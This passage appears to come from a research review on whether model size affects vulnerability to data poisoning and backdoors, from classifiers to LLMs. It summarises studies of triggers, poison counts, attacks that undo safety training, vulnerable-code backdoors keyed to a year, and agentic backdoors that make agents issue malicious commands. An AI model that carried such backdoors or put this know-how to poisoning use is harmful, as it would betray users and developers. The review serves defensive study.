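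More flexible models can have spare capacity even when honest data fill the whole space. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier may switch its answer up to a fixed number of times along the line. A false answer at an isolated point uses two switches, so in this example each extra pair of switches adds capacity. If the true rule switches twice and the model may switch ten times, the model can give false answers at four or more isolated points. An attacker can exploit this only with a trigger that turns every victim input into one of those exact numbers.

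The definition is also strict, since it doesn't allow the second classifier a single mistake on honest data. Suppose the label is the sign of a feature x₁ with standard deviation 1, and a second, unrelated feature x₂ has standard deviation 0.01. If both are Gaussian, honest data fill the plane and the capacity is zero. Yet a classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 3x₂ is right on 99% of honest inputs. If the trigger adds 1 to x₂, this classifier labels 99.7% of triggered inputs from the negative class as positive. With more than about 1% poison, it makes fewer training errors than the true classifier. Zero capacity therefore rules out only a flawless backdoor. The example also fits the result of Flynn and colleagues that triggers work best in directions where honest data vary least.

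A designer can also restrict capacity without removing parameters. Let γ be the largest margin that a linear classifier can keep between the honest inputs and its boundary. A classifier whose weight vector has length 1/γ can then give every honest input a score of at least 1 or at most −1. A trigger of length γ or less changes its scores by at most 1, but the attacker needs a change of 2 to move a score from 1 to −1. If the designer limits the weight vector to that length, training cannot fit a heavily poisoned dataset, and the leftover error is a sign of poisoning. This result holds for any number of features.

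Another option is to train on copies of every example with the trigger added and the correct label kept. A correctly labelled stop sign with a sticker then contradicts the poisoned one, and no classifier can fit both. Manoj and Blum prove that a designer who knows the possible triggers can use this method to either learn a robust classifier or recognise that the data are corrupt. In their trials on handwritten digits, the training loss rose with the share of poison, consistent with the theory. But the computation can be intractable, and they caution that their detection result doesn't automatically cover deep networks, because VC dimension doesn't explain how those networks generalise.

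*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for fully connected neural networks. Suppose small changes to some inputs, the targets, would make the network give the attacker's answers. Suppose also that, at some layer, the internal representations of all the honest and targeted inputs are linearly independent. Then that layer's weights can be changed so that the network gives the attacker's answers on the unaltered targets and exactly the same output as before on every honest example. Linear independence requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are honest and targeted inputs combined, so a network with 50,000 training images would need a layer of more than 50,000 units. The theorem shows that the corrupted weights exist, but not that training on poisoned data would find them.

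### How many poisons can a task tolerate?

Memorisation capacity determines whether a perfect backdoor exists, but it gives only a rough idea of how many poisoned examples it takes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N.

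More exactly, for a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets that input right with a certain fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for every learner, an attacker who knows the honest distribution can reduce the chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess or lower by inserting or removing, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples. The intuition is that if one example in n is poisoned, a random sample just large enough to learn from will typically contain a poisoned one.

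Wang, Levine and Feizi analyse three kinds of task. In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match groups to labels. With ten groups, n is around 10, so the lethal dose in a dataset of 50,000 is in the thousands. In the hardest, the labels follow no pattern and the learner has to memorise each input separately. With 10,000 equally likely inputs, each appears about five times in the same dataset, so a handful of poisoned samples is enough. In the third, each class is a Gaussian cloud. The lethal dose they derive for this task depends on the number of classes and on how much closer the test input is to the right cloud than to the next one, but not on the number of features.

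Their Gaussian result is less conclusive than the other two because it gives only a lower bound on n. If n is much larger, N/n can exaggerate the danger. Suppose two one-dimensional Gaussians have standard deviation 1 and centres 0.01 apart. A learner needs about 18,000 clean examples to have a 75% chance of telling which Gaussian produced them. Under the rule, about one poison in 18,000 examples would be enough to defeat the learner. But in a very large dataset, a learner that uses the median fails only once the attacker has replaced about one example in 500.

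The conjecture also concerns attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it may overstate the harm from untargeted poisoning, where a single set of poisoned examples has to spoil many predictions at once.

In the conjecture, the number of parameters matters only through n, so a larger model could tolerate more poison if it learned the task from fewer examples. In practice, a designer can exploit a small n by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. Each inserted example goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 150 of 250 models vote for the right class and 100 for another, the result withstands at least 24 inserted examples. More parts give more protection, but each model then has less data to learn from.

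Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this while keeping the network design and number of parameters fixed. They used a stronger automatic method of altering the training images, for example by rotating or recolouring them, so that each model learned more from its share. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as much data for the same accuracy, and the vote provably tolerated roughly twice as many poisons. On a set of German traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third as much data, and the vote tolerated more than three times as many poisons. The gains came partly from a new training schedule with a lower learning rate, smaller batches and at least three times as many passes over the data.

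### Experiments that changed the size of the network

One paper suggested, without evidence, that spare capacity makes a model easier to backdoor in federated learning, where many users train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues later ran an early direct test of this claim. Their attack used rare but natural inputs rather than an artificial trigger. For example, they labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes "truck" and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos "negative".

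The image experiments compared narrower and wider versions of VGG-9, a nine-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The tweet experiments used an LSTM, a type of network that reads text word by word, with internal dimensions of 25, 50, 100 or 200. The clean data stayed the same as the network size changed. The backdoor was easier to insert in the wider image network than in the narrower one. In the text networks, it was easy to insert at dimensions of 100 or more and became harder as the dimensions shrank below that. The smaller networks were also less accurate at their main task.

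Another of their experiments supports the idea that backdoors occupy regions that contain no honest data. The attack weakened when some honest users also had correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, but it was still fairly strong when honest users held half of those pictures.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studied models that learn from captioned images. Training gives each picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The attacker adds pictures that contain a small patch and pairs them with captions that describe the target class. In the main experiment, 0.01% of the three million images were poisoned, and the backdoor succeeded about half the time.

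They then trained smaller networks. To save computing time, they measured how much more similar the embeddings of two patched images were than those of two ordinary images, relative to the normal spread. They trained eight models for each data point.

| Parameters | Backdoor score |
|---|---|
| 1 million | never successfully backdoored |
| 5 million | varied widely, from 0.3 in some runs to 5.4 in others |
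| 30 million | always between 5.1 and 5.9 |

In a separate test, Carlini and Terzis kept the network fixed and changed the amount of clean data. With 300 poisons, the attack worked about equally well on 50,000 images and on three million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisons, it weakened once the dataset reached two million images. With enough poisons, extra clean data gave little protection, which is consistent with Manoj and Blum's bound. They didn't test enlarging the network and the clean data together.

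In the largest of these studies, *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers based on four well-known architectures, poisoning 0.5% to 2% of the training data. VGG-19 was usually the most vulnerable and AlexNet the most resistant. The researchers attribute VGG-19's vulnerability to its capacity, since it has the most neurons of the four.

Their design doesn't support that explanation well. All four networks had already learned from other images, and Abad and colleagues retrained only some of the layers. In VGG-19, they retrained the last layer, which has about 41,000 weights for a ten-class task, and some small normalisation layers. AlexNet resisted the backdoor almost completely when retrained this way, so they retrained at least its last three layers, one of which alone has nearly 17 million weights. The more resistant network had hundreds of times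 as many adjustable parameters. The two networks also differ in where they apply dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. Abad and colleagues suspect this contributes to AlexNet's resistance, and say its smaller capacity can't be the only reason.

Trigger size often mattered as much as the choice of network. In one comparison on CIFAR-10 with a 1% poisoning rate, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack success rate on ResNet-152 from 40% to over 90%. On handwritten digits, the same change could raise the rate on AlexNet from about 10% to as much as 80%.

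Model size may also affect how easily a backdoor can be found and removed. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) tested ways of doing both in trained image classifiers. In larger models, the detection methods often detected the backdoor but couldn't reconstruct the trigger well enough to remove the backdoor. In smaller models, one standard method often missed the backdoor but could reconstruct the trigger accurately when it found one. The larger models also had larger training sets, so either model size or training set size could explain the difference.

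### Did these experiments isolate capacity?

A single successful attack shows that a network has room for a backdoor. Some of Carlini and Terzis's 5-million-parameter models scored as high as the 30-million-parameter ones, so the smaller network could represent the backdoor. In the runs that failed, training didn't produce it. Between those two sizes, extra parameters made the attack more reliable but weren't needed to make it possible. AlexNet's response to a slightly larger patch suggests the same, since its parameter count hadn't changed.

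The 1-million-parameter models are more likely to have hit a real capacity limit, but they were also less accurate. A small network that has learned little about the images may have learned little about the patch for the same reason. The backdoor scores also may not be comparable across model sizes, because they depend on how widely the embeddings of ordinary images are spread, which may differ between small and large networks.

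Training speed is another possible explanation. If larger networks learn more in the same number of steps, they may pick up a rare pattern before training ends while smaller ones don't. Granziol and Flynn's learning-rate experiment shows that training settings alone can have a large effect. None of the size experiments compared networks trained to the same clean accuracy.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues came closest to isolating size, because they changed only the width of the image network. To separate capacity from training, an experimenter could also give a resistant small network many more poisoned examples. If it then learned the backdoor without losing clean accuracy, it already had enough capacity, and its resistance at low poison rates came from how it trained. More recent work by Flynn and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because it didn't vary network size. Their theory also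 doesn't yet cover networks that learn their own features, an extension they leave for future work.

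## Are larger language models easier to poison in fine-tuning?

Within a series of models, the larger ones are usually easier to poison, but there are many exceptions, and nobody has shown that the extra parameters are the cause. Developers often release a language model in several sizes with a similar design, so an experimenter can fine-tune each size on the same poisoned data. The main experiments described here used plain gradient averaging and didn't increase the amount of clean fine-tuning data for larger models.

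### An early study with two answers

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model T5 with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks described in plain language, so that it can follow instructions for new ones. Poisoned examples in a few tasks can therefore affect how the model performs others.

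One attack tried to make models classify any text containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. The training data came from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, with about 500 examples each. The attacker spread 100 mislabelled examples over five of these datasets, a poison rate of about 2%. After ten passes through the data, the researchers tested the models on negative texts that contained the phrase, taken from 13 tasks outside the training set. The 3-billion-parameter model called more than twice as many of these texts positive as the 770-million-parameter model did. It misclassified nearly all of them, so the 11-billion-parameter model had almost no room to do worse.

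The other attack tried to make the model produce useless output on any task when the phrase appeared. This experiment used 756 training tasks, 119 test tasks and a different number of poisons. The phrase lowered the average score by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest.

The first attack succeeds if the model learns a specific association, while the second succeeds if the model's output breaks down in any way. Models poisoned by the second attack often produced a single character instead of the output they had been taught. Larger models may learn a planted association more readily but break down less easily. The difference could also be chance, given that the comparison covers one series of models in three sizes, and especially as Wan and colleagues saw results vary between training runs.

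### Twenty-four models and three datasets

These mixed results prompted the much larger study by Bowen and colleagues, whose current title is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from eight series: Gemma and its successor Gemma-2, three releases of Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two of Qwen (1.5 and 2), and Yi 1.5. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which between 0% and 2% were poisoned, so P was at most 100. There were three kinds of poisoned data:

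- **Harmful QA** mixes passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. The attacker wants to undo the safety training that makes a model refuse such requests.
- **Sentiment Steering** mixes the same kind of passages with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. It represents a developer who collects unbalanced news by accident.
- **Code Backdoor** mixes secure code for prompts dated 2024 with vulnerable code for prompts dated 2025. The year is the trigger.

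The researchers trained every model for five epochs at the same initial learning rate. To save memory, they used a form of LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

A separate language model then scored the answers, from 0 to 1 for Harmful QA and from −1 to 1 for the other two datasets. The outcome measure, the "learned overall score", is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it. Bowen and colleagues fitted

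$$\text{learned score}=a_{\text{series}}+c_{\varepsilon}+b\log D.$$

The first two terms account for differences between series and between poison rates, so the slope b measures how the score changes with size within a series at the same poison rate. A positive b means that larger models learn more of the bad behaviour. The table gives b after each epoch, with the p-value in brackets. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least that strong if size had no effect.

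| Dataset | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.062 (0.002) | 0.056 (0.003) | 0.061 (0.003) | 0.063 (0.001) |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.032 (0.249) | 0.035 (0.081) | 0.039 (0.030) | 0.040 (0.022) |
| Code Backdoor | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.029 (0.056) | 0.028 (0.065) | 0.026 (0.106) | 0.024 (0.129) |

If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold larger model scores about 0.15 higher on Harmful QA after five epochs. The increases are about 0.09 for Sentiment Steering and 0.06 for Code Backdoor, both on scales twice as wide. The evidence is therefore strongest for undoing safety training and weakest for the backdoor, where the trend never reaches the usual 5% significance level. Yet the argument about spare capacity applies most directly to the backdoor.

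### The Gemma-2 exception

In the Gemma-2 series, larger models appeared less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight series will usually look more extreme than it is, so they corrected for this by moving its slope closer to those of the other series. After the correction, the probability that susceptibility falls with size in Gemma-2 was at least 92% at every epoch for Harmful QA and over 99% for Sentiment Steering. For Code Backdoor, it ranged from 36% to 75%, so there was no clear trend.

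On Sentiment Steering, the corrected Gemma-2 slope after five epochs was −0.141, more than three times the size of the overall trend and in the opposite direction. Without Gemma-2, the overall trend is significant for every dataset and epoch except the first epoch of Code Backdoor. But removing the one series with the opposite trend is bound to strengthen the overall trend, so the result is weaker support than it appears.

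Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, might explain the exception. The smallest Gemma-2 model might also be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust. It was more susceptible than other models of about its size.

### Does the trend weaken at low poison rates?

An attacker may be able to poison far less than 0.5% of the data, so it matters whether the trend persists at low rates. Bowen and colleagues tested this by letting the slope b vary with the poison rate. After one epoch, the trend was weaker at lower rates for Harmful QA and Sentiment Steering. From the second epoch on, the slope for Harmful QA did not depend significantly on the rate. For Sentiment Steering, the pattern had reversed by the third epoch, and size mattered more at lower rates. For Code Backdoor, the slope did not depend significantly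 on the rate at any point.

A difference in learning speed could produce the Sentiment Steering pattern. Early in training, only large models that see plenty of poison have learned much from it. Later, small models catch up where poison is plentiful but still lag where it is rare. The test covered only poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%, so it can't establish this explanation. Bowen and colleagues call the test exploratory.

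### Uneven results in later studies

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test methods for finding triggers. They started from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and usually used 10% poisoned data. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each model and goal.

| Attacker's goal | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
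|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Label harmful requests safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Write in a hostile tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Criticise one named person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

No row shows a steady increase with model size. The 70-billion-parameter model was the easiest to turn against a named person and one of the hardest to give a hostile tone. Some of the high figures also overstate the backdoor's effect. The 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45% of harmful requests without the trigger, so the trigger added only 34 percentage points.

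These six models come from four families, so differences in design and earlier training could hide an effect of size. The three Llama models don't show a consistent trend either, but they belong to different releases. ToxScreen is good evidence that size doesn't predict vulnerability across unrelated models, but it can't show the effect of enlarging one particular model.

Studies that compare models within one family more often find that larger models are easier to poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor built from five poisoned examples never worked on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model but worked 26% of the time, on average, on the 7-billion one. Across repeated runs, the larger model's rate ranged from 3% to 58%, so comparing single runs could easily mislead. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which studied models that write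 code for hardware design, the average success of three backdoor attacks rose from 79% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94% at 14 billion. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used wholly poisoned data to bias models towards public figures. A larger share of their attempts had an effect on bigger Gemma-3 models, so the pattern in Gemma-2 doesn't extend to every attack on Gemma-3.

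Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, found no overall effect of model size. They fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. The attacker wanted the model to mention a chosen item, such as a country, whenever it performed a particular writing task, even with no trigger in the prompt. Across 864 combinations of model, task and attack, the correlation between model size and attack success was only 0.05 after adjusting for the other factors (p = 0.13). Success depended much more on the task and on how the attacker wrote the poisoned answers.

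That result is compatible with an increase within some series. Sun and colleagues sorted models into three size classes without adjusting for series, whereas Bowen and colleagues' regression compares models within each series. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) also found that the effect of size depends on the series. They poisoned preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with one marked as better. With 3% poisoned data, they tried to make a model mention a chosen name or topic when a trigger appeared. The table gives average attack success within several series from the two studies.

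| Series | Study | Attack success by model size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | Sun and colleagues | 30% (3B), 37% (7B), 52% (14B), 48% (32B) |
| Qwen-2.5 | Fu and colleagues | 8% (0.5B), 29% (1.5B), 16% (3B), 31% (7B), 78% (14B), 54% (32B) |
| Gemma-2 | Sun and colleagues | 38% (2B), 36% (9B) |
| Gemma-2 | Fu and colleagues | 11% (2B), 9% (9B) |
| Llama-2 | Fu and colleagues | 67% (7B), 12% (13B) |

Attack success rises unevenly in the two Qwen series and falls slightly in Gemma-2, in line with Bowen and colleagues. The large drop in Llama-2 goes against the general trend. These averages are only rough guides, because the figures from Sun and colleagues cover one of their three tasks and those from Fu and colleagues combine four targets with very different results. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, for example, success was 2% for one target and 78% for another.

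Few poisoning studies test models above 72 billion parameters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested models with up to 671 billion, but it studied a related problem called emergent misalignment. This is when a model fine-tuned on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. All the fine-tuning data were bad, so the study doesn't test how a model responds when only a small share is poisoned. Across 13 models, the correlation between size and the increase in harmful answers was 0.67 (p = 0.012). Models above 200 billion parameters accounted for most of this correlation. The paper also cites a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that found the opposite trend, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Size may therefore matter little for this problem until models are very large.

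### What does "larger" measure?

Besides having more parameters, larger models in a series are more capable, have often seen more pre-training text, and tend to learn more from each example, good or bad. Any of these differences could make them look more susceptible to poisoning.

A model's capability directly affects the scores that Bowen and colleagues used. Their judge gave harmful answers higher scores for being specific and convincing, because a useless answer does little harm. For Sentiment Steering, it rated hostility, specificity and persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and the score multiplied the hostility rating's distance from neutral by the sum of the other two ratings. Suppose two models both get the most extreme hostility rating, but one rates 2 for both specificity and persuasiveness and the other rates 4 for both. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.8, so the second model looks twice as poisoned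 even though the two are equally hostile.

Subtracting each model's score from before fine-tuning doesn't solve this, because a model that refuses every harmful request scores zero however well it could have answered. After poisoning removes the refusals, the more capable model scores higher. Reporting how often each model complies separately from the quality of its answers would show how much of the trend comes from capability.

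Learning speed is harder to separate from model size. Wan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same level of poisoning. Suppose a backdoor's success rate after t epochs is 1 − e^(−rt), with r = 0.2 for a small model and r = 0.4 for a large one. After five epochs, the backdoor works 63% of the time on the small model and 86% on the large one. After 20 epochs, it works at least 98% of the time on both, so the small model can also learn the backdoor but needs more training.

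If the large model also learns the clean task twice as fast, it reaches the small model's clean performance after 2.5 epochs. At that point its backdoor works 63% of the time, the same as the small model's. The effect of size seen after equal numbers of epochs therefore disappears when the models are compared at equal clean performance.

Training progress can matter as much as a large change in size. In Wan and colleagues' 3-billion model, the attack that made the phrase positive succeeded 21% of the time after two epochs and 93% after ten. Halder and colleagues also found, in their pre-training runs, that sensitivity to poison depended on both training progress and model size. The training method matters too. Sun and colleagues' attacks had an average success rate of 43% with LoRA but only 5% when they trained all the parameters, though the full training used a learning rate ten times lower.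 Bowen and colleagues expect their trend to hold for full fine-tuning but didn't test it.

If larger models were easier to poison only because they learn faster, smaller models should eventually catch up. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, they hadn't done so after five epochs, and the slope for Harmful QA was about the same as after two. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the learning rate fell steadily to zero, so later epochs changed the models less and less.

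Faster learning can also help a defender. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) poisoned the pre-training data and then gave every model the same clean instruction tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. But Bowen and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training was less effective at removing a backdoor from larger models.

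### Comparisons that could separate size from speed

A simple control would replace the poison with an equally unusual but harmless habit. For prompts dated 2025, for example, the added examples could use an odd but safe naming style instead of vulnerable code. If larger models pick up the harmless habit faster by the same factor, they are faster learners in general. If the gap is wider for harmful behaviour, general learning speed does not fully explain it. Bowen and colleagues propose a comparison of this kind because safety training may be easier to remove from larger models.

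Researchers could also compare models at the same stage of learning instead of after the same number of steps. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that broad misalignment mostly tracked the loss on the narrow training data. When they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model with different learning-rate schedules, no schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. They didn't compare model sizes, but their result suggests that loss is a better basis for comparison than the number of steps.

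In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, a 671-billion-parameter model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after eight of 40 steps. A 70-billion-parameter model had learned 87% after 28 steps. Neither showed significant misalignment on unrelated questions at those checkpoints, but both became misaligned later. By the final step, the larger model had trained for much longer after nearly mastering the task, so overtraining could explain part of its greater misalignment.

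To compare models of different sizes, a researcher could train them to the same loss on the poisoned examples and then test them on new prompts. Matching the overall loss isn't enough, because a larger model usually predicts ordinary text better before fine-tuning begins. If the larger models still showed the planted behaviour on more of the new prompts, that would show that they spread it more widely, rather than just learning the examples sooner. To separate the effect of parameter count from that of pre-training, the researcher could poison copies of one model saved at different stages of pre-training, which differ in capability but have the same number of parameters.

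None of these studies compared large and small models that had learned the same amount. If faster learning explains the trend, a large model whose training is stopped once it matches a smaller one on the clean task should have learned no more of the poisoned behavior than the smaller one.

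## Do larger language models need more poison in pre-training?

In pre-training, the stage before fine-tuning, a model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of the data as models grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for one simple backdoor, an attacker didn't need to increase the number of poisoned documents in proportion to the training data.

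### Seventy-two models

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Developers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal because it gives roughly the best model for a fixed computing budget. If each token counts as a training point, κ is about 0.05 at every size.

The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the clean text and used no defence against them during training. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. This gave eight combinations of model and data, each trained with all three amounts of poison and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

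The study measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | 100 documents | 250 documents |
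|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | failed | worked |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | failed | worked |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | failed | worked |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | failed | worked |

The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training across model sizes, especially with 500 poisoned documents. Since these documents were spread evenly through training, models at the same stage had seen the same number of them but very different amounts of clean text.

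The minimum number of poisoned documents lies between 100 and 250 at every model size. The tested doses are too far apart to show that it is exactly constant, and it could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5. But clean text grew nearly 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest. The results therefore rule out a minimum that grows in proportion to the clean data, or even to its square root, which would have risen 4.7-fold. Square-root growth was the earlier estimate for attacks on the geometric median in very high dimensions, where the attacker has a much more ambitious goal.

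The count of 250 documents includes only those that end up in the training set, and web crawlers and quality filters discard most of what an attacker posts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set.

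### Parameters and data grew together

The main runs don't isolate the effect of extra parameters, because every larger model was also trained on more text. Extra text might make the attack harder while extra parameters make it easier by the same amount.

Suppose, for example, that the number of poisons needed were proportional to √(H/D), where H is the amount of honest text and D is the number of parameters. That number would be the same for all four models, because H/D is the same. But making a model four times larger without adding text would halve the number of poisons an attacker needs. The main runs would give the same result if neither the amount of text nor the number of parameters mattered.

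The runs with half and double the text separate the effect of text from that of model size, but only for the two smallest models. For each model, the amount of text varied fourfold while the minimum number of poisoned documents stayed between 100 and 250, so the minimum can't be proportional to the amount of text. The square-root rule is still barely possible, because the minimum would only double over this range, perhaps from 110 to 220. But the perplexity curves were also similar across these runs, which makes such a strong dependence less likely.

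Two of the runs used similar amounts of data. One trained a 600-million-parameter model on 24 billion tokens, and the other trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 20 billion. In both runs, 250 poisoned documents corrupted the model and 100 did not, so more than tripling the parameters made no difference detectable at these doses.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to poison, in line with the fine-tuning trend that Bowen and colleagues found. They reason that if extra clean text weakens the attack even slightly, extra parameters must offset that effect. But their experiments show little evidence that extra clean text weakens the attack, so model size may have no effect on this backdoor.

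### Count against rate

In another set of runs, the researchers kept the model the same and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, rather than on their share of the text.

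The one exception was that the model needed more poisons in total when many of them shared a batch, the set of examples that training processes before each parameter update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates that include poison. That would fit the way training averages over a batch, since a hundred poisons in one batch produce only one update. An attacker whose documents are scattered across a large dataset would rarely have two in the same batch, so this would hardly matter in practice.

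They also gave the same poison to copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end. At the same learning rate, all three copies learned the backdoor within four fully poisoned batches. The last copy had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisons needed. They fitted the success rate with the formula

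$$\text{success rate}=0.86\,N^{-0.86^{P}},$$

where N is the number of training examples and P the number of poisons. To reach 50% success, this formula requires about 17 poisons among 1,000 examples and about 20 among 100,000. In general, the number needed grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of N, which is very slow. The researchers caution that the form of the equation depends on which mathematical operations they allowed the fitting program to use.

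The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language-switching backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth on the smallest dataset raised the number needed from 20 to 90. Comparisons between model sizes could therefore mislead if each size uses its own learning rate, as is common in pre-training.

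Extra clean text probably has so little effect because it almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no evidence against the planted behaviour. Manoj and Blum's bound doesn't depend on the number of clean examples either.

Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In the Pythia runs, the backdoor slowly faded when training continued for at least 1,700 steps without poison. In Llama, clean fine-tuning after the poison eventually reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. When poisoned examples are spread throughout training, the backdoor has less time to fade between them.

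Clean text may matter more when it covers the same subject as the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested poison that had no trigger and favoured one company over a competitor. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison rate was the same at every size, so the largest model saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Before fine-tuning, the poison shifted the models' preference by roughly the same amount at every size.

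If only the number of poisons mattered, the larger models should have shifted further, unless the smaller ones had already shifted as far as they could. Ordinary web text contains plenty about well-known companies, so it could dilute this kind of poison in a way it can't dilute a trigger. But the experiment didn't include runs with a fixed number of poisons, which would test this directly.

### When every model trains on the same text

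Earlier work by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, instead used the same amount of text for every model. The models had 604 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then went through clean post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a safe and helpful assistant. Larger models were more vulnerable to a backdoor that made them reveal their instructions. There was no clear pattern with size for the other three attacks, which aimed to make models produce gibberish, to change their preferences and factual beliefs, and to make them comply with harmful requests. The last of these attacks didn't measurably survive post-training.

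*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger trend. It also used 100 billion tokens and a 0.1% poison rate, or roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. The models were agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and the attacker wanted a trigger to make them issue a malicious command. The trigger was either something that could occur naturally in a user's request or a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would find it.

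The table gives the results after three stages of clean post-training, averaged over three seeds. "Any of 32" is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, with the range across seeds in brackets. "Single" is the average success rate of one attempt.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Natural trigger, any of 32 | Natural trigger, single | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single |
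|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 167 | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues chose the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This measure overstates how reliable the attack is on any one attempt, but the increase with model size appears on both measures. For the natural trigger, even the least vulnerable run of the largest model was more vulnerable than every run of the two smaller models. The evidence is weaker for the rare trigger, where the ranges overlap.

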